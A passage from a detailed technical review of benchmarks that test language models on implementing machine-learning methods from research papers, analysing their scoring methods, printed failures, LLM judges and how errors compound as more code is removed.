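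One of the failures the team shows is an ALiBi layer. Its attention scores had four axes, but the line that multiplied them by the values named only three, so PyTorch stopped with an error. Naming the fourth axis might have replaced the error with a worse bug. An earlier line had ordered the values' axes so that this multiplication would sum over the different texts in the batch rather than over the words of one text. If the scores' axes were in the same order, the repaired program would have run, but each word would have collected information from unrelated texts.

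Nearly all the named categories are crashes or broken interfaces. The percentages fit a total of 54 errors, yet Qwen failed 79 tasks. The other 25 programs may have run but performed too poorly to pass, or the team may have classified only some of the failures. If those programs ran, they would be more useful for judging how well the model understood the descriptions.

### Removing the description

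Wang and colleagues reran two of the models without the descriptions to see how much the descriptions helped. They did not compare shorter descriptions with more detailed ones.

| Tasks | GPT-4o-mini, with description | GPT-4o-mini, without | Qwen-2.5-72B, with description | Qwen-2.5-72B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (66) | 30.3% | 37.9% | 42.4% | 44.8% |
| Deep learning (55) | 23.6% | 20.0% | 25.5% | 21.8% |

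Both models did better on the classical algorithms when they were given no description. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized these algorithms, and that the descriptions made the prompts longer and added requirements to follow. The descriptions helped on the deep-learning tasks, and they take this as a sign that descriptions are important for less common methods.

However, the gain is only two deep-learning tasks for each model, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini passed 13 with descriptions and 11 without, and Qwen passed 14 with and 12 without.

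More strikingly, the models could pass 11 or 12 deep-learning tasks without being told how the method works. They may have remembered the designs, since LabML's code is public. Wang and colleagues argue that the code is harder for a model to learn because LabML mixes it with explanations in HTML, and that rewriting the instructions further reduced the risk of memorization. But LabML's Transformer-XL page refers readers to an ordinary Python file for the attention layer, and rewriting the instructions doesn't remove the code from a model's training data. The models may instead have written something simpler than the intended method that performed well enough to pass.

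### Could an ordinary Transformer pass?

If a language model is asked for a Transformer with a limited attention span but writes an ordinary one with the right class name, the code will still run and train. The result then depends on how well the trained module performs.

If the task calls for sliding-window attention, a network that wrongly uses full attention may well do better than the reference. *MSWA* (2025) compares the two designs on a collection of Wikipedia articles, using perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. Full attention over 1,024 tokens reached 28.61. A window of 128 tokens reached 30.70, but needed only an eighth of the computation for attention.

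These figures give a rough estimate of the relative performance score. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it is 3.35 for full attention and 3.42 for the window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, guessing at random would give a loss of 10.82. If that is the worst value, the ordinary Transformer scores (10.82 − 3.35) / (10.82 − 3.42), or about 1.01. This is slightly above the reference's score of 1, even though the ordinary Transformer lacks the windowed attention that the task is about.

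If the task is to implement Transformer-XL, an ordinary Transformer would probably do somewhat worse because it lacks the stored results. But on the same scale, a network with perplexity 10% higher than the reference's would still score about 0.99. Scoring perplexity directly could give a different figure, and the paper doesn't say which measure the language-modelling tasks use.

Relative time wouldn't reliably expose the substitution either, because a simple implementation of sliding-window attention computes every score and then masks the distant ones, which takes about as long as full attention.

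The same difficulty affects many other architectures. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-weight baseline Transformer and 19 modified versions of it on the same data with the same training settings. Averaged over 12 language tests, seven of the modified versions scored so close to the baseline that the difference could have come from the random seed. One of them, DenseFormer, gives each layer a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs. An implementation that left this feature out would probably pass a performance test. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues had already found that most of the modifications they tested did not meaningfully improve performance.

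When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, the loss rose by just 2.4%, but average accuracy on the 12 tests fell by 16 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the loss might mistake the sigmoid version for a correct implementation of ordinary attention.

### Checking whether the code followed the instructions

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may pass with simpler code that ignores the description. They expect such shortcuts to perform worse than the reference, but the sliding-window example contradicts this. They also had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade code for 30 randomly chosen module tasks on how closely it followed the instructions, using a scale from 0 to 5. Three of the paper's co-authors graded the same code.

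The co-authors gave Claude's code an average score of 4.48, GPT-4o's 4.31, Qwen-2.5-72B's 4.23 and Llama-3.1-405B's 3.97. The LLM judges gave slightly higher scores and also ranked Claude first. These scores are high for models that failed more than half of the tasks. Most of the code apparently resembled the description closely, but a single wrong axis can crash an otherwise faithful program.

Code with missing steps can also score highly. The grading instructions allow a score above 4 when the code matches 80–90% of the description, although critical steps are supposed to be exact. An ordinary Transformer is nearly the same as a limited-span one, so its grade would depend on whether the judge considered the span critical.

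Such a departure can look small, as in a printed example involving a Switch Transformer layer. The layer contains several small networks called experts and sends each token to one of them. When an expert receives more tokens than its capacity, the layer can drop the surplus. If 12 tokens go to an expert with room for 10, GPT-4o's code keeps 10 and counts two as dropped, while Qwen's code sets the expert's count to zero and reports all 12 as dropped. Qwen's code still runs, and a training test would not reveal the mistake if the capacity limit was switched off or rarely reached.

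### What training gains over comparing tensors

The main advantage of Wang and colleagues' method is that it accepts correct code written differently. The testers don't need to copy weights from one program to the other or match up their layers, as they would for a comparison like RD²Bench's.

In ALiBi, for example, with a slope of 0.5, a program can add −1, −0.5 and 0 to the three attention scores for the third word in a text, or it can add 0, 0.5 and 1. The softmax gives the same weights either way, because adding the same constant to every score in a row does not change its output. A test that compared the scores before the softmax would give different results for two equally correct programs.

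Training can also reveal faults that a comparison of outputs misses, such as badly chosen starting weights or a mistake that leaves the forward pass intact but stops some weights from updating. But correct code can fail because of an unlucky seed, especially if the performance threshold is strict.

Testers could also check the limited span with little compute, and without matching weights or a trained network. They could feed a 1,000-word text through a single attention layer with a window of 128, change the first word, and run it again. The output for the last word should stay exactly the same, whereas in an ordinary Transformer layer it would almost certainly change.

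## Filling in functions removed from research code in SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-BENCH and RECODE-H

In RD²Bench and MLAlgo-Bench, a model writes a self-contained module. SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-BENCH and RECODE-H instead start from the code released with a paper. The benchmark's builders delete the body of a function that carries out part of the paper's method, and a language model writes it again from the paper and the remaining code. The builders then check the new function on its own with unit tests, mostly by comparing its output with the original's.

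*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 100 such tasks, drawn from 36 language-processing papers published in 2024. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 28, from 23 papers published in the previous five years. *RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 102, from papers published since 2023 in several fields, including computer vision and graph learning, and uses a simulated reviewer to comment on failed attempts. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) groups SciReplicate-Bench with ResearchCodeBench as tests of how faithfully code follows a paper. All the models in the three benchmark studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

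### What the surrounding code does

Output values are easier to compare here than in RD²Bench because the rest of the program stays fixed. If the missing function is a network's forward pass, the remaining code still creates the layers, so the original and new functions can use the same layers and weights. The remaining code also loads the data and sets many of the hyperparameters. If the outputs differ, the new function is almost certainly the cause.

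The same code also reveals much about the missing function. The function's signature names its inputs and outputs, and the class around it may list every layer the function should use. A model that finds two linear layers named `gate` and `value` can guess, without reading the paper, that the function multiplies their outputs. How much this helps depends on how much code is missing, which AutoExperiment varies deliberately.

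The papers are also easier to work from than most. Yan and colleagues accepted only well-documented methods with enough implementation detail, and Xiang and colleagues excluded repositories with poorly structured code or ambiguous documentation. Xiang and colleagues then rearranged the code to put each algorithm in a single function and removed its randomness, which took about 12 hours per paper.

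### An attention layer, removed and rewritten

One LMR-BENCH task, for example, covers part of the Native Sparse Attention architecture, which Yuan, Gao and colleagues published in 2025. The architecture saves computation by letting each word attend to only part of a long text. One branch of the layer attends to a few selected blocks of words and another to a sliding window of recent words. A third branch, which the task leaves out, uses compressed summaries. Each branch has a gate, a number that scales its output before the layer adds the outputs together.

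The annotators deleted the function's body but left its signature and documentation. In simplified form, the model sees this:

```python
def nsa(q, k, v, g_slc, g_swa, block_indices,
        block_size=64, window_size=0, scale=None):
    # write this part
```

The queries, keys and values come first, then the gates for the two branches. `block_indices` lists the blocks selected for each word. The documentation also gives the order of every tensor's axes. Selecting the blocks is a central idea of the paper, but another part of the program does that, so the model only has to use the selected blocks.

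Yan and colleagues print an attempt by OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding. It comes down to this:

```python
    q = q * scale
    w_slc = softmax(einsum('bthd,bshd->bths', q * g_slc, k))
    w_swa = softmax(einsum('bthd,bshd->bths', q * g_swa, k))
    return (einsum('bths,bshd->bthd', w_slc, v)
          + einsum('bths,bshd->bthd', w_swa, v))
```

The code never uses `block_indices` or `window_size`. Both branches compute ordinary attention over the whole text, including later words. The gates also wrongly scale the queries instead of the outputs.

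A small numerical test would expose the error. Suppose the text has four words in blocks of two, and the test computes the output for the last word. The second block is selected, its gate is 0.5, and the window has length 0, so the sliding branch has nothing to attend to. All four keys are identical, so attention takes a plain average of the values it covers. With values of 8, 0, 2 and 4, the correct function averages 2 and 4 and multiplies by the gate, which gives 1.5. The generated function averages all four values in each branch and adds the results, which gives 7, but it would still pass a test that checked only the output's shape.

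This code would crash first on most realistic inputs. The documentation requires at least 16 query heads for every key head, but the code uses the same letter, `h`, for both head axes. PyTorch raises an error unless there is only one key head, which it silently broadcasts across the query heads.

Yan and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent's reading of the paper, since software that extracts text from PDFs often garbles formulas. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also ignored the block indices and window size described in the function's own documentation.

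### How Claude got from 7 tasks to 39

In SciReplicate-Bench, the model always receives the function's signature and the LaTeX source of the passage that describes the algorithm. Each task has ten test cases drawn from the datasets in the authors' repository, and the model's function must reproduce the reference output on all ten.

Xiang and colleagues also built a scaffold with two agents. The paper agent searches the rest of the paper and the works it cites, then writes a report on whatever the passage left out. The code agent takes the report, searches the repository and the web, writes the function, and runs it to find errors. The table gives the execution accuracy of each model with neither agent, with one, and with both. DeepSeek-V3 is the only open-weight model, and o3-mini appears three times because the team varied how long it reasons.

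| Model | Neither agent | Paper agent only | Code agent only | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% | 5% | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 2% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 4% | 22% | 25% |
| o3-mini, medium | 4% | 6% | 22% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| o3-mini, low | 8% | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| o3-mini, high | 7% | 7% | 16% | 16% |
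| Average | 5.4% | 4.8% | 21.0% | 23.5% |

The code agent accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The paper agent didn't help on its own. Adding it to the code agent led to 2.5 more completed tasks per 100 on average, though Claude completed seven more.

The scores in the first column are low partly because the models had no access to the repository. A function from a research program often calls helper functions defined elsewhere, and a model can't infer their names or what they return. Without either agent, 80.3% of the programs stopped with "syntax errors", a term Xiang and colleagues evidently use to cover misuse of the repository's own code. With both agents, 24.9% did.

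These error rates suggest that the agents mainly got more code to run. Without agents, about 20% of the programs ran and 5.4% were correct, so about 27% of the running programs were correct. With both agents, the same rough calculation gives 31%, which means more than two thirds of the programs that ran still gave wrong results. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the tasks on which code ran without them were probably easier.

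Longer reasoning didn't help o3-mini, and Xiang and colleagues attribute its small gains to "overthinking", by which they mean it reasoned about the code instead of looking things up. Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini opened repository files 25 times on average, compared with 210 for the other models. But it was the only reasoning model in the study, so this may be specific to o3-mini.

### Does a reasoning-graph score of 0.73 show understanding?

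Xiang and colleagues wanted to separate understanding an algorithm from coding it, so they devised a second score. The model has to divide its code into steps and put a comment above each one. The steps become the nodes of a graph. An edge runs from one step to another if the second uses a variable that the first set or last changed. GPT-4o then matches the generated steps with those in a graph that annotators prepared from the reference code. The score adds up the weights of the matched nodes and edges:

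S = Σ s(node) + Σ s(edge)

A node's weight depends on the complexity of its code, measured by the number of variables, function calls, arithmetic operations and lines. An edge's weight is the product of the weights of the two nodes it joins. Both sets of weights are then normalised. The definition doesn't include a rule for dividing the total between nodes and edges, so I assume here that each set makes up half of it.

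The attention function from the first section computes the scores, applies the softmax and takes the weighted sum. If these three steps are nodes with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the two edges have products of 0.125 and 0.0625, which normalise to two thirds and one third. A program that skipped the softmax would match nodes worth 0.75 but neither edge, since both edges touch the missing step. It would score half of 0.75, or 0.375.

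Without agents, the models averaged 0.73 on this measure but solved about 5% of the tasks. Xiang and colleagues conclude that language models "can comprehend algorithm logic" but have trouble implementing it.

The measure is too lenient to support that. GPT-4o is given only the comments when it matches the steps, not the code beneath them, and the prompt tells the model writing the code to keep implementation details out of its comments. Versions A and B of the attention function, which differ only in the axis of the softmax, could therefore have identical comments. Their edges, which come from the code, would also match because data flows through both versions in the same way, so both would get full marks.

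In the Native Sparse Attention attempt, one comment reads "Compute attention scores for selected blocks", but the line below it computes scores for every word in the text. A matcher that used only the comment would give credit for a step that the code doesn't perform.

The reasoning-graph score also poorly predicts which model will succeed. With both agents, o3-mini at its highest setting had the best reasoning-graph score, 0.81, and the worst execution accuracy, 16%. Claude scored 0.79 and 39%.

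A score of 0.73 probably shows that the models knew roughly which steps the algorithm has. But they were given a passage describing those steps, and paraphrasing it in comments would earn much of that score. The test cases check whether the models understood each step well enough to compute it correctly, and most of the programs that ran failed those tests.

### Details that are missing from the paper or contradicted by the code

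Some of those failures weren't the model's fault. Xiang and colleagues compared every reference function with its description and noted what a programmer could not have learned from the passage. They sort the missing details into four groups:

- hyperparameters and settings, such as thresholds, batch sizes, the rule for initialising a vector, or which distance measure to use
- safeguards for arithmetic, such as adding a small constant before taking a logarithm
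- implementation logic, such as where to apply dropout or how to format the input
- coding strategy, such as caching or a rule for stopping early

A model can often find the first kind elsewhere in the paper or in the repository's configuration files. The rest are mostly conventions of the field, which programmers learn by reading similar code.

The team then gave three models these notes along with the task, and ran both agents again. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 22% to 47%, well above Claude's 39% without the notes. GPT-4o-mini rose only from 17% to 22%, and o3-mini at its lowest setting from 18% to 22%. Xiang and colleagues call missing and inconsistent descriptions a key barrier. For DeepSeek-V3 they clearly were. The other two models still failed nearly four tasks in five with the gaps filled in, so something else was holding them back. (Some later systems try to recover such details automatically.)

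Contradictions between paper and code were much rarer than omissions, but they affect the scoring. The expected outputs come from the code, so a function that follows the paper can fail, as with ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues mention that reasonable code can also fail because of small differences in implementation. For example, calling PyTorch's cross-entropy function and writing the formula out by hand can give slightly different results, and the difference can carry through to the final output.

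### When the tests and the judge disagree

LMR-BENCH checks each generated function with test cases, about three per task, and with an LLM judge that compares the function with the reference. The judge classifies the function as having wrong logic, having the right logic but mistakes in the code, or being completely correct. Human experts also graded the same functions. Yan and colleagues tested three commercial models, first with a single prompt containing the paper and the relevant code, and then as OpenHands agents that could explore the repository and run programs. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

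| Model | Setting | Passed all tests (of 28) | Completely correct, LLM judge | Completely correct, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single prompt | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Single prompt | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| o4-mini | Single prompt | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | Agent | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Agent | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | Agent | 10 | 10 | 11 |

GPT-4.1 has the widest gap between test results and the judge's verdicts. With a single prompt, it wrote 12 functions that passed every test, but the judge approved only two of its functions in total, so the judge found fault with at least ten functions that had passed.

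Yan and colleagues think the judge relies too heavily on the reference code and marks down correct functions written in a different way. Their comparison with human graders supports this: the judge and the humans chose the same category 62.5% of the time, and in most disagreements the humans accepted code that the judge rejected. The judge's prompt contains the task instruction and the two functions but not the paper, so the judge can check whether the code resembles the reference but has little basis for deciding whether a different approach is also faithful.

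Weak tests are probably part of the explanation too. Three test cases can easily miss a mistake, and human graders approved only nine of GPT-4.1's functions, although twelve passed the tests. But the graders made mistakes too. Yan and colleagues write in the preprint of their paper that graders often marked unfamiliar but plausible code as logically correct even when its output was wrong.

Whether a test catches an error can depend on its inputs, as another printed failure shows. The task was to implement the loss function of Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Without its optional extras, the loss is −log σ(βx), where σ is the sigmoid function, x measures how far the model has moved towards the better answer, and β is a constant, typically between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent, running o4-mini, divided by β instead of multiplying.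 With x = 1 and β = 0.1, the correct loss is about 0.64 and the agent's is about 0.00005. With β = 1, the two losses are identical, so a test would miss the error. The method dates from 2023 and its code is public, so a model can get even a well-known formula wrong.

Only two of LMR-BENCH's 28 tasks are in its category for neural network architectures, so it provides little evidence about architectures in particular. The largest categories are training objectives, with seven tasks, and evaluation metrics, with five. SciReplicate-Bench's main scores also combine architecture components with loss functions, search algorithms and other kinds of code.

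Yan and colleagues also tested whether the surrounding code helps by removing it. Agents running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini passed 7, 9 and 10 tasks with the full repository, and 6, 9 and 11 with only the paper. In SciReplicate-Bench, by contrast, the code agent nearly quadrupled the average score. Yan and colleagues explain that most of their functions are self-contained and need little from other files. The experiments also differ because SciReplicate-Bench's code agent added both access to the repository and the ability to run code, while the OpenHands agents presumably could still run code after losing the repository.

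The agents failed most often because they didn't fully understand the problem (43.1% of failures), for example leaving out a stopping rule that the paper only implies. Fragile code caused 27.6% of failures, trouble finding things in other files 13.8%, and badly extracted papers 10.3%. Yan and colleagues call the remaining 5.2% policy errors. In one of these, OpenAI's service flagged the prompt as a possible violation of its usage rules and the function stayed empty, which the benchmark counts as a failure to implement the paper.

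### Five levels of feedback in RECODE-H

People rarely get research code right on the first try, so RECODE-H gives each model ten turns per task. The tasks tend to be larger than in the other two benchmarks, often several functions or a whole class, and the source papers include new architectures such as Differential Transformer and iTransformer. After each failed submission the model gets feedback at one of five levels:

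- Level 0: the news that the code failed, with the execution log
- Level 1: also a short description of the error
- Level 2: also an explanation of why it occurred
- Level 3: also instructions in words for fixing it
- Level 4: also the relevant reference code

OpenAI's o4-mini writes the feedback. The tests run the original and generated code with the same random seed and compare the results. Annotators made sure that the tests cover at least 80% of the reference code. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within ten turns.

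| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4% | 45.1% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 24.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 10.8% | 26.5% | 43.1% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 47.1% | 58.8% |
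| GPT-5-nano | 5.9% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 19.6% | 35.3% |
| Average | 14.6% | 27.0% | 38.2% | 43.3% | 58.5% |

On average, the level 4 hint adds the most, at 15.3 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for level 1, 11.2 for level 2 and 5.0 for level 3. Miao and colleagues instead describe diminishing returns, with the largest boost often coming from the first hint. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved no more tasks with instructions in words than with an explanation alone.

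At level 4 the model mostly has to fit a known answer into the program, so the score is weak evidence of whether it could implement the paper. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved almost as many tasks as GPT-5 at that level, but only about a third as many at level 0. At the middle levels, too, the model gets more help than a colleague who had only read the paper could give, because the feedback model sees the reference code and describes in words how the attempt differs from it. Level 0 is closest to implementing a paper whose code is unavailable, but even there the model sees the results of tests built from the original code.

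In a trial with 50 attempts, human feedback raised the pass rate less than feedback from o4-mini, the simulated expert. Miao and colleagues say the human comments were often incomplete and dealt with surface problems.

More turns also seem to help. With 15 turns instead of 10, GPT-5's score reportedly rose from 29.4% to 54.9% at level 0 and from 63.7% to 96.3% at level 3. But four of the five 15-turn scores don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 102, so they may come from a different set of tasks.

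### What the models could not have known

Miao and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors by cause. They compared 100 of its decisions with human judgments, and 98% matched. Only 11% of GPT-5's own errors were ordinary programming mistakes. In 34%, the code contradicted something in the paper or the instructions. In another 50%, the code required knowledge that was in neither, such as an unstated hyperparameter, a convention of the field or a preference of the original programmer. For the other models, such missing knowledge accounted for between a third and just over half of the errors.

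Miao and colleagues take the results as a sign that models lack scientific grounding. But part of the problem must lie in the tasks, because even an expert who knows the field's conventions can't infer a programmer's private preferences from a paper.

One of their own examples shows how a test can reject reasonable code. Min-p sampling, a rule for choosing a language model's next word, drops every word whose probability is below some fraction of the highest one. The original code also keeps a minimum number of words, a safeguard that the quoted description of the method doesn't mention. The model included the safeguard anyway, presumably because the setting appears in the surrounding class, but implemented it differently. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the cutoff works out to 0.3, and at least two words must be kept. The first word stays, and either of the others can join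 it. If the original code keeps the second and the new code keeps the third, the outputs don't match. The feedback lists ties like this as a reason for the failed test. When there are no ties, the two versions keep the same words.

### Memory of the original code

The original repositories are public, so the missing function may be in a model's training data. Xiang and colleagues used only papers from 2024 to reduce this risk, but some of the models they tested came out in 2025 and could have been trained on some of that code.

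Miao and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing results on papers from different years. GPT-5 solved 58.8% of the tasks from 2023, 68.5% of those from 2024 and 83.3% of those from 2025. If the models relied on memory, the older papers should have been easier.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Tasks from different years may differ in difficulty, and only about 17 date from 2023. A paper's official year can also be later than its first public version. The min-p paper, for example, appeared at a 2025 conference, but a version was public in July 2024. Most importantly, the scores in this comparison match the overall results at level 4, where the feedback supplies the reference code. A model given that code has little need for memory, so a comparison at level 0 would be a much better test.

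## Raising difficulty by removing more code in AutoExperiment

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that varies how much code is missing from a task, whereas SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-BENCH and RECODE-H each fix the amount in advance. An agent (a language model working inside a scaffold) receives a paper, the paper's code with n functions removed, and the command that runs an experiment. The agent must write the missing functions and then run the experiment. If n is 0, it only has to run existing code. As n grows, the task gets closer to implementing the paper from scratch.

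### From 85 functions to a set of tasks

Kim and colleagues chose 85 removable functions from the code of four papers. Each task removes n of these functions from one paper's code, with n going up to five. Removing five is still far from requiring a whole implementation. One of the four repositories supplies 33 of the 85 functions, so even its hardest tasks leave 28 of them in place.

An attempt succeeds if the experiment's results are within 5% of the original ones. If the tolerance is relative, an experiment with an original accuracy of 80% passes with anything from 76% to 84%. This criterion therefore applies to the program as a whole, unlike single-function tests, which check a missing function on its own.

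Checking the program's results, rather than comparing each function with the original, is useful when several functions are missing. Suppose a program has an attention function and a larger block that calls it. If only the attention function is missing, the new version must accept tensors with their axes in the order the block uses. If both are missing, the agent can choose any order, provided the two functions agree. A comparison with the original attention function would reject working code that used a different order.

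As in MLAlgo-Bench, code that departs from the paper can still perform well enough to pass, and correct code can fail because of an unlucky seed.

### The arithmetic of several functions

Even if no function gets harder, a task with more missing functions is harder because the agent needs to get all of them right. Suppose an agent has a 0.8 chance of writing each function correctly, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of completing a task with n missing functions is 0.8ⁿ:

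| Missing functions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

An agent that writes 80% of functions correctly would thus fail about two thirds of the five-function tasks. To complete 80% of those tasks, it would need to write about 96% of functions correctly.

The same arithmetic appears in studies of agents on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail at every point of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of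 getting 69 steps in a row right. That calculation is only a baseline, since agents sometimes correct their mistakes, and one mistake can lead to others.

Compounding may also help explain the results in *EXP-Bench* (Kon et al., 2026). Agents scored 20–35% on individual aspects of an experiment, such as design or implementation, but completed only 0.5% of whole experiments. An agent with a 27% chance of meeting each of four independent requirements would meet all four about 0.5% of the time.

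### Did success fall faster than compounding predicts?

Kim and colleagues write that performance "degrades rapidly" as n increases. They give exact success rates for one and two missing functions and plot the rest. The table compares four agents' two-function success rates with the square of their one-function rates, which is the rate we would expect if errors were independent.

| One function missing | Two missing, if errors are independent | Two missing, measured |
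|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

All four agents did worse than predicted, but not by much. The best agent's success rate fell by 26.9 percentage points, 23.2 of which are explained by compounding. The measured rates are consistent with a set of 94 two-function tasks, of which the best agent completed nine. The prediction was between 12 and 13, and chance alone would typically change the number completed by about three. The fourth agent had the largest shortfall, completing two tasks when about seven were predicted.

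Squaring the success rate for one missing function may give too low a prediction for two, so a small shortfall could understate a real effect. An agent has to run the experiment only once per task, however many functions are missing. If the best agent could run it 90% of the time with no code missing, its 36.5% success rate with one function missing would imply a rate of about 40.6% per function, and the prediction for two functions would rise from 13.3% to 14.8%. Kim and colleagues did not run the tasks with n = 0, so nobody knows how much of the failure comes from running the experiment.

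Differences between repositories also raise the success rate on two-function tasks above the square of the one-function rate. If an agent can write 60% of the functions in one repository and 10% of those in another, it would complete 35% of one-function tasks drawn equally from the two. For pairs of functions from the same repository, its success rates would be 36% and 1%, an average of 18.5%, whereas squaring 35% gives 12.3%.

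Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes the general point that a curve of success against task length cannot separate what happens within a task from differences between tasks. Zhao ran four experiments with two open-weight models on a synthetic task whose steps can be checked one by one. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in the short and long versions. Much of this drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the long version's prompt.

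Something similar might happen in AutoExperiment. With two functions missing, the agent has more to write, and it can no longer use either function as a clue to the other. One could test this by removing the same function alone and then together with a second one, checking each time whether the agent's version of it is correct. AutoExperiment's own score can't show this because it depends on the final result.

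The mix of tasks also changes with n. A repository with 33 removable functions gives 33 possible tasks at n = 1 and 237,336 at n = 5, while one with ten functions gives 10 and 252. The largest repository therefore supplies 39% of the possible tasks at n = 1 and 86% at n = 5. Unless the sampling corrects for this, the five-function score mostly measures performance on one paper's code. If that code is harder than the rest, the shift will lower success as n rises, in addition to any effect of compounding. Tasks with more missing functions are also checked on more results, while the agent's budget stays the same.

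### One attempt and five

Kim and colleagues also let agents try the same task several times. One agent completed 35.3% of the one-function tasks (30 of 85) on a single attempt and 48.2% (41 of 85) at least once in five attempts.

If every attempt at every task had a 35.3% chance, independently of the others, five attempts would succeed at least once on

1 − (1 − 0.353)⁵ ≈ 0.89

or 89% of the tasks. The agent fell far short of that, so its failures must have clustered on the same functions. It could write some of them nearly every time, and others hardly ever. In the simplest version of this picture, the 44 functions it never restored are out of its reach, and it gets the other 41 right in about 73% of attempts.

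Clustering limits how much extra attempts can help when more functions are missing. Five functions drawn at random from all 85, regardless of repository, would have about a 2.3% chance of all being among the 41 that the agent can write. More attempts would not raise the agent's success rate above that, because the task fails if even one function is out of its reach.

Reaching the five-attempt figure in practice also requires someone to pick out the successful attempt. Kim and colleagues see the gap between one attempt and five as a reason to build verifiers, programs that judge which attempt is right. A person implementing a published paper could compare each attempt's results with the paper's, but they would have to run the experiment every time and would miss errors that barely affect the results.

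### Agents that can run and repair their code

Some of the systems in the study used a fixed ("agentless") harness, a program that takes the model through preset steps. Others could interact with the code, for example by running it, reading the error and trying again. Kim and colleagues report that the interactive agents can outperform the fixed harnesses. This agrees with the gains from the code agent in SciReplicate-Bench.

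The size of the advantage is uncertain. The fixed harnesses' success rates are consistent with a set of about 36 tasks, not 85, so the two kinds of system may have attempted different tasks. With 36 tasks, each task changes the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, and a measured rate of around 35% could easily be eight points too high or too low.

Interaction probably helps less with each additional missing function. A run that finishes with poor accuracy produces no error message identifying the faulty line. The agent still knows where to look if only one function was missing, but if five were missing, any of its implementations could be wrong, or two could be reasonable individually but incompatible.

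### Counting functions instead of assigning labels

The number of missing functions, n, is a more objective measure of difficulty than the labels that Chen and colleagues assigned by hand in RD²Bench. Two people who build the same task will agree on n, and they can make new tasks at any level without asking an expert to rate them.

Evaluators can make AutoExperiment harder as models improve by removing more functions. If errors are independent, an agent that writes 80% of functions correctly and one that writes 90% differ by ten points on one-function tasks, but they complete 33% and 59% of five-function tasks. The harder levels are nearly useless for the agents in the study, because a per-function rate of 35.3% predicts 4.4% success with three missing functions and 0.5% with five. Kim and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR in 2026, but the 35.3% rate comes from the June 2025 version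 of the paper. The harder levels would probably be more useful for testing the more capable models of late 2026.

If errors were independent, we could calculate the five-function score from the one-function score. Removing more code therefore reveals something new about a model only where the results differ from that calculation, for instance because the agent loses track of a larger job or repairs its early mistakes.

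The main problem with measuring difficulty by the number of missing functions is that functions are not equally hard. An agent with a 95% chance of implementing each of five easy functions completes all five about 77% of the time. If it has a 30% chance on one difficult function, the task with n = 1 is much harder. The count also depends on how the original programmer divided the code. A programmer could write a Transformer block as one long function or split it into five, so the same architecture could count as one missing function or five.

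Counting lines of code would not solve this. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 coding agents on 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. Among the bugs whose correct fix changed at most ten lines in one file, there were 12 that no agent fixed and 25 that every agent fixed. The size of the fix did not differ significantly between the two groups.

One of the 12 was in the plotting library matplotlib, where a figure's resolution doubled on some high-resolution screens each time a program saved and reloaded it. The correct fix is three lines long, but finding it requires knowing that the library stores the original resolution separately. A small piece of an architecture's code can be difficult in the same way, such as the single argument that sets the softmax axis in an attention layer.

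Hand-assigned labels were no better for these 12 bugs. Annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour to fix, and that four would take less than 15 minutes.

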